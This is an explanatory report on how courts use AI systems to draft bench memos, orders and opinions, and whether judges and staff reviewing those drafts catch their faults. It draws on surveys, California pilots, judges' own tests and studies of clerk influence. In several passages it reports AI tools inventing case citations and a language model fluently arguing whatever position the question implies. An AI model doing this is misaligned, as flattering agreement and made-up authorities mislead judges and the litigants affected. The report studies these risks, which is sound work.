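# Can human reviewers judge the quality of legal analyses drafted by AI?

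## Who drafts for judges, and what it means to review a draft

Judges sign a lot of text that someone else drafted. In the United States, much of it comes from law clerks, who are lawyers, usually recent graduates, who research and draft for one judge. Some courts have begun to give part of that work to AI systems, which summarise filings, write research memos and draft orders and opinions. These courts say that a human reviewer still reads each draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. The reviewer is usually the judge or a lawyer working for the judge.

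The arrangement depends on whether the reviewer can tell a sound legal analysis from an unsound one. A well-written memo may cite a case that does not exist or omit the one precedent that would change the result, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the prose. How often reviewers notice such faults is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires knowing how drafts are produced and what can be wrong with them.

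### From the briefs to the signature

The parties file briefs (their written arguments) and point the judge to the record, which consists of the filings, evidence and transcripts of the case. On appeal, a law clerk typically reads all this and writes a bench memo, a neutral internal memo that summarises the case, analyses the law and often recommends a result. According to the *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, most judges want a bench memo of a page or two without much independent research, and some do not want the clerk's view of the merits. Georgetown Law's guide *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) treats the recommendation as a normal part of the memo.

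Judges in busy courts rely heavily on bench memos. *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes the chambers of Judge Callahan on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where four law clerks read the briefs, examine the record and write bench memos for her review. The clerks also use research guides from staff attorneys, who work for the court as a whole and are called research attorneys in some trial courts. Sometimes all the judges on an appeals panel share one clerk's memo. Herrmann, a corporate lawyer, objected to that practice for reasons unrelated to AI. He proposed that each judge's chambers write its own memo, so that a panel would not rely on one young lawyer's analysis.

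After the judge decides a case, alone or with colleagues, a clerk often writes the draft opinion, a proposed text of the court's reasons for the judge to edit and sign. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2018) gives a typical sequence: the clerk writes an outline, the judge comments, the clerk writes a draft, the judge comments again, and a second clerk may read it. This lets the judge review the reasoning in outline, while it is still easy to change. An AI system can produce the finished text in one step, in which case the judge sees the structure, authorities and conclusion all at once.

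Trial courts produce more orders than opinions. Some trial judges want a memo on every motion with a recommended ruling, and some also want a proposed order. In some courts, the judge has the winning side write the order, and a law clerk then checks it against what the judge decided. Clerks also review opinions that the judge drafted. The Federal Judicial Center has a checklist for this, and it advises having a clerk who did not work on an opinion check the citations in the last draft.

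### Where AI systems enter

Judges have used AI at nearly every point in this sequence. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, feeds the filings into a tool that returns a timeline and the parties' claims. He may then ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided on his judgment. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks AI for the controlling authorities on a subject. Bloomberg Law reported in *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) that other federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions and procedural histories.

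The judges who spoke to Wu about drafting said they decide first and then have the tool write. The order matters for review because a judge who has already decided can check the draft against that decision. A draft that arrives earlier may influence the decision. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, raised this concern about both AI-drafted rulings and rulings proposed by law clerks. Software adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking.

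Many of the tools pair a language model with a search engine. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage word by word. On its own, it can produce a plausible name for a case that doesn't exist, or a quotation nobody wrote. Such made-up content is called a hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to reduce this risk, and Rodriguez (2025), in *Judging AI*, explains it as two steps. The system first searches a chosen set of documents, such as a trial record or a database of decisions, for the passages most relevant to the user's question. It then gives the question and those passages to the language model, which writes its answer from them. For a research memo, the question might be which legal standard governs a motion and how the evidence bears on it. The answer usually links to the passages so that the reader can open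 them. The method does not guarantee that the search found the right passages, or that a linked passage supports the sentence beside it.

Rodriguez tried this on a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He had already published his own ruling on the claims, and he kept it out of the system. The tool, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (now an old model), made 1,685 summaries of the documents and then wrote 12 pages on one legal claim. He found two or three pages relevant. The rest dealt with other provisions of the law and with parties who were not challenging this one, and the passage on standing, the right to bring the claim, was generic. When he narrowed the request to facts and spelled out what he wanted, he got ten pages that he called impressive, with specific and accurate examples from the testimony. Few reviewers will have his advantage of having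 decided the case before reading the draft.

### How many courts do this

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a Northwestern University survey that Rodriguez co-authored. In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, including 22.4% who used one daily or weekly, while 38.4% had never used any of them.

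The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two of the 110 judges who answered that question (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. With so few replies, the sampling error on the headline figures is about nine percentage points either way. Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been more or less likely to answer, and only six appeals judges replied. The answers are ten months old, which is a long time in this field.

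The figure for drafting may leave out AI use by judges' staff. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and a few did not know whether their staff used it. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report such use than to over-report it. About a quarter of judges had no official policy on it. So a reviewer may be reading an AI draft without knowing it. One judge recounted that a law clerk, who had just researched and written a memo herself, asked an AI system out of curiosity for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

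In a 2025 survey of state courts that LawSites covered in *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025), 70% of respondents said that their courts did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. All 13 used generative AI, mainly for administrative work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. But the interviewers had picked early adopters, so this result is weak evidence about judges in general.

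Two California pilots come closer to routine AI drafting in court. Both use Learned Hand, a tool from a company of the same name that a former federal law clerk founded in 2024. It runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court gave it to six civil judges and their research attorneys in February 2026. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to CalMatters's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The tool summarises motions, does research and drafts tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. The Los Angeles pilot runs until early 2027 and mainly concerns class settlements and motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial), according to Infobae's *Jueces de Los Ángeles implementan inteligencia artificial para agilizar fallos* (2026).

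It is unclear how far the Los Angeles drafts reach real litigants. When the pilot became public, *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reported court officials as saying that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. A spokesperson later told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions it had already decided, and that real use was months if not years away. However, the contract allows tests on live cases.

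Riverside County's pilot is smaller. Under a $10,000 agreement, seven civil and probate attorneys use the tool, mostly to draft research memos. The court's chief executive said that nobody there uses it to draft tentative rulings. A staff lawyer is therefore the first to review the tool's drafts, and the judge sees what that lawyer passes on.

The Los Angeles court says it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis. It did not explain to CalMatters how it measures these qualities. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but the company had published no results when CalMatters wrote. For now, outsiders must rely mostly on the court's assurance that somebody reviews the drafts.

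### What a good draft has to get right

"Quality" is too loose a word to measure. For a bench memo, an order or a draft opinion it breaks down into six parts:

1. The authorities exist. Every case, statute and quotation is real.
2. The authorities support the claim. A citation to a real source that does not say what the draft claims is an unsupported citation.
3. The draft states the record correctly, down to who said what, on which date and on which page.
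4. Nothing important is missing: no controlling precedent, no serious argument from the losing side, no awkward piece of evidence.
5. The reasoning holds. The conclusion follows from the law and the facts as the draft gives them.
6. The result is defensible, in the sense that a competent judge could reach it on this law and this record.

Four of these closely match the checklist in the Federal Judicial Center's handbook. A clerk checking an opinion should confirm that the cited cases support the propositions they are cited for, and should compare factual statements with the original transcripts and documents instead of trusting the briefs. The clerk should also check that the opinion states and answers the losing party's arguments, and that clear reasoning supports the conclusions. The checklist has no separate item for whether the authorities exist. Clerks check the party names, volume,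 page and year, which would expose an invented case, although they do this on the assumption that the case exists. The judge decides the result, but the clerk verifies that the court has jurisdiction and that the opinion states the procedural status correctly.

A draft can pass on one part and fail on another. In Rodriguez's test, the parties disagreed about which constitutional standard applied, and the AI system chose strict scrutiny, the demanding standard he had also chosen. He suspected it did so because the plaintiffs, who argued for that standard, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If he was right, the draft reached the correct standard for a legally irrelevant reason, and a reviewer who checked only the answer would have missed the problem.

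### The two errors of review

In this report, a draft is faulty if it fails on any of the six parts badly enough that a careful judge would not sign it unchanged. A reviewer can make two errors. The first is accepting a faulty draft, which leads the court to issue a bad order. The second is rejecting a sound draft, which wastes time, and if it happens often the court would have done better to write the document itself. "Correcting" a passage that was right counts as the second error.

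The detection rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer catches. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are faulty, and a reviewer stops 15 of them along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. The detection rate is 75%, and the reviewer wrongly stops 10% of the sound drafts. Of the 77 drafts that go through, 5 are faulty. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because someone who refuses every draft has a detection rate of 100% but also stops all 80 sound ones. Someone who signs every draft is right about 80 of the 100 but has a detection rate of zero.

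If the drafts improve so that only 4 in 100 are faulty, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 3 of the 4 but also stops about 10 sound drafts. Far fewer bad orders go out, but most of the objections are now mistaken, and a reviewer who learns this may start to object less.

Researchers also count detection by individual fault, which can give a very different number. If a memo contains five invented citations and the reviewer strikes out one, the reviewer has noticed a problem with the draft but let 80% of the faults through.

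Either way, someone other than the reviewer has to know which drafts are faulty. An experimenter can plant the errors, but a court learns of an error its reviewer missed only when someone else finds it. In 2025, for example, lawyers alerted two federal judges to errors in orders prepared with AI.

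## Four views on whether review can work

Nearly everyone in this debate wants a human to review drafts by today's AI systems, but they disagree about how much the review achieves. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested a drafting tool on his own voting-rights case, thinks a careful judge can stay in charge of an AI draft. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, worries that the draft influences the judge before the review starts. The two co-founded a judges' group on AI, and in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) both recommend education to address the invented citations that keep turning up in court filings. Other researchers think whether review works depends on the task. The law professor Eugene Volokh would test the drafts themselves by having experts compare them with human work.

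### An AI draft is like a clerk's draft

When the Los Angeles pilot became public, the court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, told the Los Angeles Times that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafting, and that this help does not replace the judge's role in deciding. On this view, a judge who can responsibly sign an opinion drafted by a recent graduate can also sign an AI draft after the same review. Shlomo Klapper, the former law clerk who founded Learned Hand, calls his tool a "judicial sous chef" and says that help with drafting gives judges more time to decide. He remembers cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five spare hours to read the motions.

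The judge stays in charge by deciding before the tool writes and by checking the draft against its sources. In Wu's article, Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, describes an AI draft as a starting point to which the judge adds facts, case law and findings. Rodriguez has moved toward this practice since *Judging AI*, where he wrote that he did not use AI to draft orders he would file. By April 2026 he sometimes did, in areas of law he knew well, where he could compare the draft with his own knowledge as well as with his decision.

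Reviewers depend on links to the sources to check a draft. Klapper says that Learned Hand compares every sentence of a generated order with its citations, and that judges can open each source themselves. Rodriguez asked an intern and an AI tool to summarise testimony about curbside voting, in which an election worker brings the ballot out to the voter's car. The intern's summary was more focused, and Rodriguez thought it would have been better to paste into an opinion. The tool's summary was more general, but it drew on several witnesses and gave the transcript page and line for its statements. Where it seemed shallow, his staff clicked through to the testimony. His chambers has also used a second tool, Clearbrief, to check his own drafts before publication. It scores how well the cited authority supports each sentence, so AI can help with the review as well as the writing.

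Rodriguez also argues that AI review should be compared with how judges and lawyers already work. Some judges are careless or overworked, and a judge who wants to skip the research can already copy the winning side's brief. Lawyers cited nonexistent cases long before chatbots. He argues that a ban would not protect litigants from such people and would make it harder for courts to catch false citations in briefs. He also finds it odd to trust judges with life-or-death decisions but not with the choice of a research tool. Judges who accept AI output uncritically will damage their reputations and be reversed more often. Similarly, David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, says in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that chambers should teach interns when not to use AI instead of forbidding it.

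But reputation and reversal discipline a judge only when somebody notices the problem. State rules require Los Angeles judges to consider disclosing that they used the tool, but don't require them to disclose it. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Rodriguez's, decided an appeal in the voting-rights litigation and could not establish from his ruling alone what part AI had played. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) describes a footnote in which Judge Edith Jones noted that Rodriguez had told a newspaper about using AI in a Texas election case, and wrote that it was uncertain whether this was the same case. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes her as adding that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". Rodriguez had already explained in *Judging AI* that his staff used the tool to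 find documents and testimony, and that he had it draft findings only after publishing his own.

Rodriguez concedes two psychological risks. A judge may anchor on an AI answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. A judge may also accept an answer because it matches what they already believe (confirmation bias), though Rodriguez replies that this happens without AI too. Schlegel gives both risks much more weight.

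### The draft shapes the reviewer's thinking

A language model tends to support whatever position the question implies. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, says this can help an advocate, whose job is to build the strongest case for one side, but can mislead a judge. If a judge asks why a police search was unlawful, the model will probably argue fluently that it was, and the judge may take this as independent confirmation. The danger is greatest before the judge has read the record and heard the arguments. Schlegel advises judges to start with issues where they already know the answer, such as a straightforward motion to suppress (a request to exclude evidence).

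That advice is close to what Rodriguez does, but Schlegel's argument raises a problem for judges who decide first. A judge who decides and then asks for a draft has told the system which conclusion to support. The draft will support the decision and probably won't test it. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites a study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, which found judges working in this order. Liu and Li warned that judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that supports their own decisions. Deciding first protects judges against anchoring on the machine's answer, but it may make confirmation bias worse.

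The same is true of a draft by a clerk whom the judge has told the outcome, but a clerk can object. Schlegel, in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, gives an example from his own chambers. He loaded a new case into a research tool that drew on real legal authorities and instructed it in detail, in stages, to verify the authorities the parties cited, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline, and only then to write a neutral bench memo that did not recommend a result. The memo was organised and careful, with no obvious hallucinations. His law clerk then came in and correctly suggested that the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide.

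Schlegel accepts that he could add a step that checks for mootness, but he points out that the clerk needed no such instruction and that the next case may depend on something else nobody thought to list. This one anecdote doesn't show how often tools miss such things or how often clerks catch them, but it does show why links to sources are not enough. A reviewer could have opened every source in that memo, found each one accurate, and still missed the problem. The clerk found it because she had thought about the case itself, and a court that uses AI drafts to do without that second reader loses this check.

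A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, said that a tentative ruling becomes the judge's reference point even if the judge rejects it. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has a more basic objection. He told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology that hallucinates and that nobody fully understands. Citation checks partly address hallucination. The lack of understanding is harder to address, because a supervisor learns over time where a particular clerk tends to go wrong, while a reviewer may have no comparable sense of where an AI draft is likely to fail.

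### What the reviewer sees on the screen

Nielsen and colleagues, who work in law and computer science at Harvard, attribute part of the problem to the chat window. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A chat window shows only one of them and doesn't indicate how much the others would have varied. Seeing any single answer, even a bad or random one, can anchor a person's thinking.

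Their main example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. Judge Kevin Newsom considered whether work on an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He thought about it for hours, found the dictionaries unhelpful, and put the question to AI chatbots. He described this in a separate opinion and printed the exchanges in an appendix. One of the chatbots was Bard, which Google had replaced with Gemini three months before the decision. When Nielsen and colleagues ran the same prompts about a year later, the answers from Google's models had changed, even in their overall direction. The chatbots' answers could not have changed the result in *Snell*, because the court decided the case on other grounds. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom collected many answers from several models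 and looked for what they had in common.

Newsom asked about the meaning of one word and published his exchanges with the chatbots, though he said little about when they took place. A draft opinion contains many choices, such as which precedent to lead with or how to describe a witness, and the reviewer normally sees only one version of each.

Nielsen and colleagues propose "AI-resilient interfaces", which help users notice when a model has made a mistake or a choice that does not suit the context, and recover from it easily. For a long filing, the tool could highlight the important parts and leave the whole text in place, so that the judge can skim without losing anything. With a summary, the judge cannot see what was left out. For a research question, the tool could show several answers side by side and mark where their citations differ. They also demonstrate ChainForge, free software that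 sends one prompt to several models many times and saves the results with the time and the exact wording. Newsom could have used it to rerun his questions when the model changed, and to avoid copying his exchanges into an appendix by hand.

On this view, design can reduce the draft's influence, but the proposal has drawbacks. A judge who has to compare five drafts may lose the time that the first draft saved, although software can help pick out the differences. The team also acknowledges that the answers can agree and still be wrong, since models can share a mistake. The newest of these interfaces have improved general reading and writing in tests, but researchers have not yet confirmed those gains in legal work.

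### Review works where checking is quick

The third position starts from how much work checking takes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using one of the most repetitive jobs in the Los Angeles court. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, so nobody on the other side points out defects in the request. The court receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt-collection cases. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that averaged about 55 pages in the team's sample.

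The team built an assistant that goes through a fixed list of requirements. For each one, it recommends an answer and quotes the lines or tables in the file that support it. For the time limit on suing, for example, the complaint must state the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. Finding the date may mean reading through account records, some of them scanned images. Once the assistant has highlighted the date in the declaration, the reviewer can check it and do the subtraction in seconds.

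Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanation from evidence. An explanation of how the system reached its answer may be inaccurate, and it can make people trust a wrong answer more. A quotation from the file gives the reviewer something to check. Their assistant selects and verifies quotations first, then writes its recommendation from them. A system that writes first and looks for sources afterwards is more likely to make claims that its sources do not support. If they are right, AI will help most where people would otherwise have to search a lot, and the team found the largest gains there in its experiment with law students.

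A similar division of tasks appears in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, with 1,559 trial judges, some of whom were trained to use it. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, the training moved judges away from broad legal questions, where the risk of hallucination is higher, and towards editing and summarising. It also made them more likely to decide a case themselves and use AI only to write up the reasons. The researchers argue for AI as limited support, with the decision left to the judge. This fits the point about how much work checking takes. A judge may have to redo the research to check the answer to an open question about the law, but she already knows what a clearer version of her own paragraph should say.

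Quick checking has limits even in debt cases. If the assistant quotes a payment date, the reviewer can check the quotation. If it reports that the file contains no such date, the reviewer has no quotation to check and may have to search the file. A quoted date can also be accurate while another document in the file contradicts it. Lawyers also settled the list of requirements for the debt cases in advance, whereas Schlegel's bench memo had no complete list, which is how the tool missed the mootness problem.

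Courts also have to keep AI to the tasks that suit it, but Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will be tempted to use it for the tasks that don't. Judges have more reason to ask for help when they are stuck, as Newsom was, than when a case is easy. But in a hard case the model may be more likely to fail and the judge less able to tell. If their hypothesis is right, a tool that works well on routine motions could still do harm, because judges would rely on it most in the cases where review is weakest.

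### Test the drafts themselves

Volokh (2019) presented *Chief Justice Robots* as a thought experiment, written before any AI system could produce a usable legal opinion. He starts from the premise that courts should look at the output, not the method. If a system reliably produces opinions that people regard as sound, he argues, it should be judged by how its work compares with that of the people who would otherwise do it, regardless of whether it "understands" the law.

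He calls his comparison the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in the American folk tale who raced a steam drill and won. Volokh points out that the victory was beside the point, because the railway could not hire a whole team of John Henrys. The drill only had to beat the average worker. For staff attorneys who draft opinions, the test would run roughly as follows:

1. The organisers choose a group of ordinary performers from the pool that the program might replace, say ten staff attorneys.
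2. The program and the attorneys all write opinions in the same cases, say ten of them.
3. A panel of experts, such as ten retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one.
4. The panel members say which opinions persuade them.
5. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average attorney. A cautious court could require a large majority of the panel instead of a bare one.

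The standard a drafting program must meet depends on who otherwise does the work, so one that drafts for a supreme court would have to match the people who draft for that court, not the average lawyer.

In the simplest use, the judge chooses the result and the program writes the opinion. If the draft does not convince the judge, the judge can ask for one that reaches the opposite result and compare the two. A more ambitious program would also recommend the result. In Volokh's notation, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, M(r), for each possible result r, estimate how persuasive each opinion is, P(M(r)), and submit the one that scores highest.

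Volokh proposes a variant for lawyers' briefs that tests whether human review adds anything. The panel compares the program's unedited briefs with briefs that the program drafted and a human lawyer edited. If the panel sees no difference, the editing adds nothing measurable and the client can stop paying for it. A court could run the same comparison on bench memos or draft opinions.

Volokh would eventually let a program decide cases, after whatever constitutional changes that required, if judges almost never had to revise its drafts and its opinions also passed the blind test. A law firm similarly checks a junior lawyer's briefs one at a time, then makes the lawyer a partner and stops checking, which Volokh describes as a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. The blind test matters more than the revision rate, because a low revision rate could result from either good drafts or automation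 bias.

### Persuasive or correct?

One objection to Volokh's test is that a persuasive opinion may be wrong. He replies that people disagree about what is correct, and that the same person may find several answers to a legal question defensible, so testing cannot be postponed until lawyers settle the matter. In his view, an evaluator who finds an opinion persuasive has already concluded that its result is legally correct, in whatever sense of "correct" the evaluator uses. Ordinary litigation works the same way, since the side that persuades the judge wins. Evaluators might be manipulated, but they would be retired judges with decades of practice at resisting skilled advocates. Volokh doubts that anyone could reasonably want more from a drafter, human or AI, than the ability to persuade them.

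The reply works best for questions of judgment, such as whether someone behaved reasonably, where there is no answer key. It works much less well for other things a draft has to get right, such as whether a case exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and what a witness said on a given page. These do not depend on whether anyone is persuaded, and a panel that only reads the opinions could prefer one that rests on an invented precedent.

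Volokh himself would score fact-finding on accuracy rather than persuasion. He would give the program and several experienced judges recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence came out later. Some witnesses would be lying and some mistaken. The same approach would suit citations and quotations, which organisers can check in advance.

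Other critics reject judging by output alone, and Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reports that experts were divided on it from the start. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat describes the view of Frank Pasquale, a Cornell law professor, that AI tools produce text that looks like the result of human reasoning without doing any reasoning. Volokh would say that this does not matter if the text is good enough. It may still matter to a reviewer, because a well-organised memo from a clerk is some evidence that the clerk worked through the case, while an AI system can organise a memo equally well whether or not the analysis is sound.

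At the same event, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest raised the problem of model drift, in which a system changes in ways its designers did not intend. A test result applies only to the version tested, so courts whose tools run on other companies' models would have to repeat the test when those models change. Even a current result describes the drafts on average, so a judge still has to decide whether to sign a particular memo.

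### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether the public should accept rulings that a machine drafted. Much of it turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- How closely do judges review the drafts of clerks and staff attorneys, and does the review change anything? Rodriguez and Klapper's comparison is reassuring only if that review works.
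- What do AI legal drafts get wrong? Links help with invented cases and unsupported citations. They do much less for an omission like the one Schlegel's clerk caught.
- Is a legal draft quicker to check than to write? This seems likely for a payment date in a debt file. It is far less clear for a bench memo on an unsettled point of law.
- Do experienced lawyers agree on what a good analysis is? If panel members disagree widely, the outcome of Volokh's test will depend on who sits on the panel.
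- Do reviewers catch the mistakes in AI output, or does the draft lead them to miss errors they would have noticed on their own?
- Which procedures raise the detection rate without leading reviewers to reject too many sound drafts? The candidates so far include deciding first, quoting the evidence and showing several answers side by side.

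## What judges' review of clerks' and staff attorneys' drafts shows

The case for treating an AI draft like a clerk's draft assumes that judges catch the errors in clerks' drafts. There is little direct evidence on this, because clerks' drafts and judges' corrections rarely become public, so outsiders can't count the errors that judges removed or missed. Researchers have instead looked for signs of the drafter in what courts publish, such as votes that shift when the clerks change. The closest thing to a test of review comes from a veterans' benefits tribunal, which for nearly 15 years had a second group of lawyers review a random sample of its draft decisions.

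### Clerks' influence on Supreme Court votes

Most justices of the US Supreme Court can hire up to four clerks, who stay for a year. Most clerks come from leading law schools and have already clerked for a lower court. Besides drafting, they often try to persuade the justice to reach a particular result. If justices relied on clerks only for research and writing, the clerks' politics should not affect the justices' votes.

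Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, tested this on 66,209 votes from 1960 to 2009. Their title comes from William Rehnquist, later chief justice, who thought it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent judge would give up his own view of the law because a new graduate told him to. A database classed each vote as liberal or conservative, and the team scored each clerk as more liberal or more conservative by the candidates the clerk had donated to. Of the 1,599 clerks, 72% had donated at some point. Very few had done so before their clerkship, so the team had to assume that their politics stayed much the same afterwards.

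Justices choose their own clerks, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A justice who is becoming more liberal may hire more liberal clerks and also cast more liberal votes, without the clerks causing anything. But justices hire early. The 62 former clerks who gave the team a hiring date had received their offers ten months before starting, on average, so each year's clerks reflect what the justice thought some time before. The team therefore compared changes from one term to the next:

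Δv = β × Δc + other influences

Here Δv is the change in the share of a justice's votes that were conservative, and Δc is the change in the average conservatism of that justice's clerks. The other influences include anything that affected the whole court that term and each justice's own long-run trend. β measures the clerks' effect, provided that justices did not hire clerks in anticipation of changes in their own views. As a check, the team tested clerks from the two terms before and the two terms after, and detected no link between those clerks' politics and the justice's votes.

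The effect was small. Clerks who were one standard deviation more conservative raised the justice's share of conservative votes by about one percentage point. Justices cast about 4% more conservative votes with their most conservative group of clerks than with their most liberal group. The true effect may be larger, because the missing donation records make the measurement less accurate. In a simulation that accounted for this, the effect was about twice as large.

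The effect varied widely by type of case. The same comparison gave 17% more conservative votes in cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times*, 22% more in cases that experts rated as legally major, and 12% more in cases that closely divided the justices. In the remaining cases, the team found little or no effect.

Bonica and colleagues conclude that clerks influence justices mostly by persuading them. Clerks had the most influence in the cases that a justice was most likely to study closely. If busy justices were handing decisions over, clerks should have had the most influence in minor cases, where the justice pays least attention. The team also found no sign that a justice's age or experience affected how much influence clerks had.

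This should somewhat reassure those who compare AI drafts to clerks' drafts, because it suggests that the justices were not signing whatever their clerks gave them. But it also suggests that a reviewer can pay close attention to a case and still absorb the preferences of the person who prepared it. Whether that is a failure of review depends on why the vote changed. A clerk may have had the better argument, and the study measures which way the justices voted, not whether their votes were sound. The study also covers an unusually well-staffed court, which decided about 92 cases a term in the 2000s. A trial judge with a crowded motions calendar works in very different conditions.

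An earlier study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Peppers and Zorn, 2008), reported a much stronger influence. Peppers and Zorn collected the party loyalties of 532 former clerks and estimated that the clerks' politics had about a third as much effect on votes as the justice's own. Bonica and colleagues object that, with this method, a gradual change in a justice's views can look like the influence of the clerks. Their own design deals with that problem, so their smaller estimate is safer to rely on.

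They also describe a draft that changed the result of a case. In *Sanders v. United States* (1963), the justices had agreed on an outcome, and Justice William Brennan asked his clerk Richard Posner, later a well-known federal judge, to draft the opinion. Posner apparently misunderstood and wrote an opinion for the opposite outcome. Brennan and other justices found it so convincing that they changed their votes, even though they had decided the outcome before seeing a draft, as judges who draft with AI say they do. They may have been right to do so, in which case the mistaken draft improved the decision.

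Votes do not reveal who wrote the opinions. Rosenthal and Yoon studied that question in 2011 by measuring how much each justice's writing style varied. They counted common function words, such as "the" and "of", which writers use with little thought. Style should vary more from year to year for justices who rely on clerks to write, because the clerks change. They found that the styles of most justices then on the court varied more than those of their predecessors, which suggests that clerks were writing more of the text. Bonica and colleagues used the same measure to test whether clerks influence votes more when they do more of the writing. The estimate was in that direction but too imprecise to be conclusive. Variation in style is also weak evidence about how judges review drafts, because a judge may check every step of an argument without changing the wording.

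### Staff attorneys and routine appeals

Drafting by staff is more controversial in the federal courts of appeals, where judges have many more cases. According to *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource*, an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, the number of cases per judge rose from 137 in 1978 to around 330 in the early 2010s, even though the number of judgeships had nearly tripled since 1950. The courts responded by hearing oral argument in a smaller share of cases and publishing fewer of their opinions. Unpublished opinions are usually short and do not bind the court in later cases. The courts also had staff attorneys prepare dispositions, the documents that decide appeals.

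Richman and Reynolds (1996), in *Elitism Expediency and the New Certiorari*, attacked this system. Certiorari is how the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear. A losing party in a federal trial court normally has a right to appeal, but Richman and Reynolds argued that the appeals courts had begun to choose too, giving some appeals full treatment and others very little, and that the parties who lost out were mainly those with little money or power. They wanted Congress to create many more appellate judgeships. The article's subtitle is a requiem for "the Learned Hand tradition". Learned Hand was a celebrated twentieth-century appeals judge, and the Los Angeles drafting tool is named after him.

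They also criticized the role of staff in deciding where judges' attention goes. Richman told a federal commission in 1998 that judges were not making the key decisions about how to spend their own time, because law clerks and central staff screened the appeals. He said the number of clerks had tripled in 30 years, and that central staff, which had not existed 30 years earlier, now outnumbered the judges in most circuits (the regional appeals courts).

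Defenders of the system reply that many appeals are routine. The losing party may raise a point that the court settled years ago, or ask it to reweigh evidence that it has no power to reweigh. Three judges gain little from hearing argument in such a case, and a long opinion would add nothing to the law. They can spend the hours saved on difficult cases, where a mistake would also affect later litigants. New judgeships cost money and need an act of Congress, so without sorting, most courts would realistically have to give every case less time.

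This is a good argument for giving cases unequal attention, but it relies on someone sorting them correctly. If a staff attorney labels an appeal routine and drafts a two-paragraph disposition, the judge sees what looks like a simple question, and a difficulty the attorney missed may not appear in the draft at all. Similarly, nothing in the AI system's memo pointed to the mootness problem that Schlegel's clerk noticed. A court that let an AI system both pick out the easy motions and draft the rulings would be relying on it for the analysis and for deciding how closely to check that analysis.

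No one in the debate has measured how often judges miss errors in these short drafts, but accounts from government agencies give some idea of how caseload affects review. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how the Social Security Administration decides disability claims. The agency's judges hear the evidence and decide, but they may rely on support staff to write the first draft. In theory the judge catches errors before the decision goes out, but caseload pressure may make this check less rigorous in practice. In 2018 about 1,500 judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or roughly 500 each, about two every working day.

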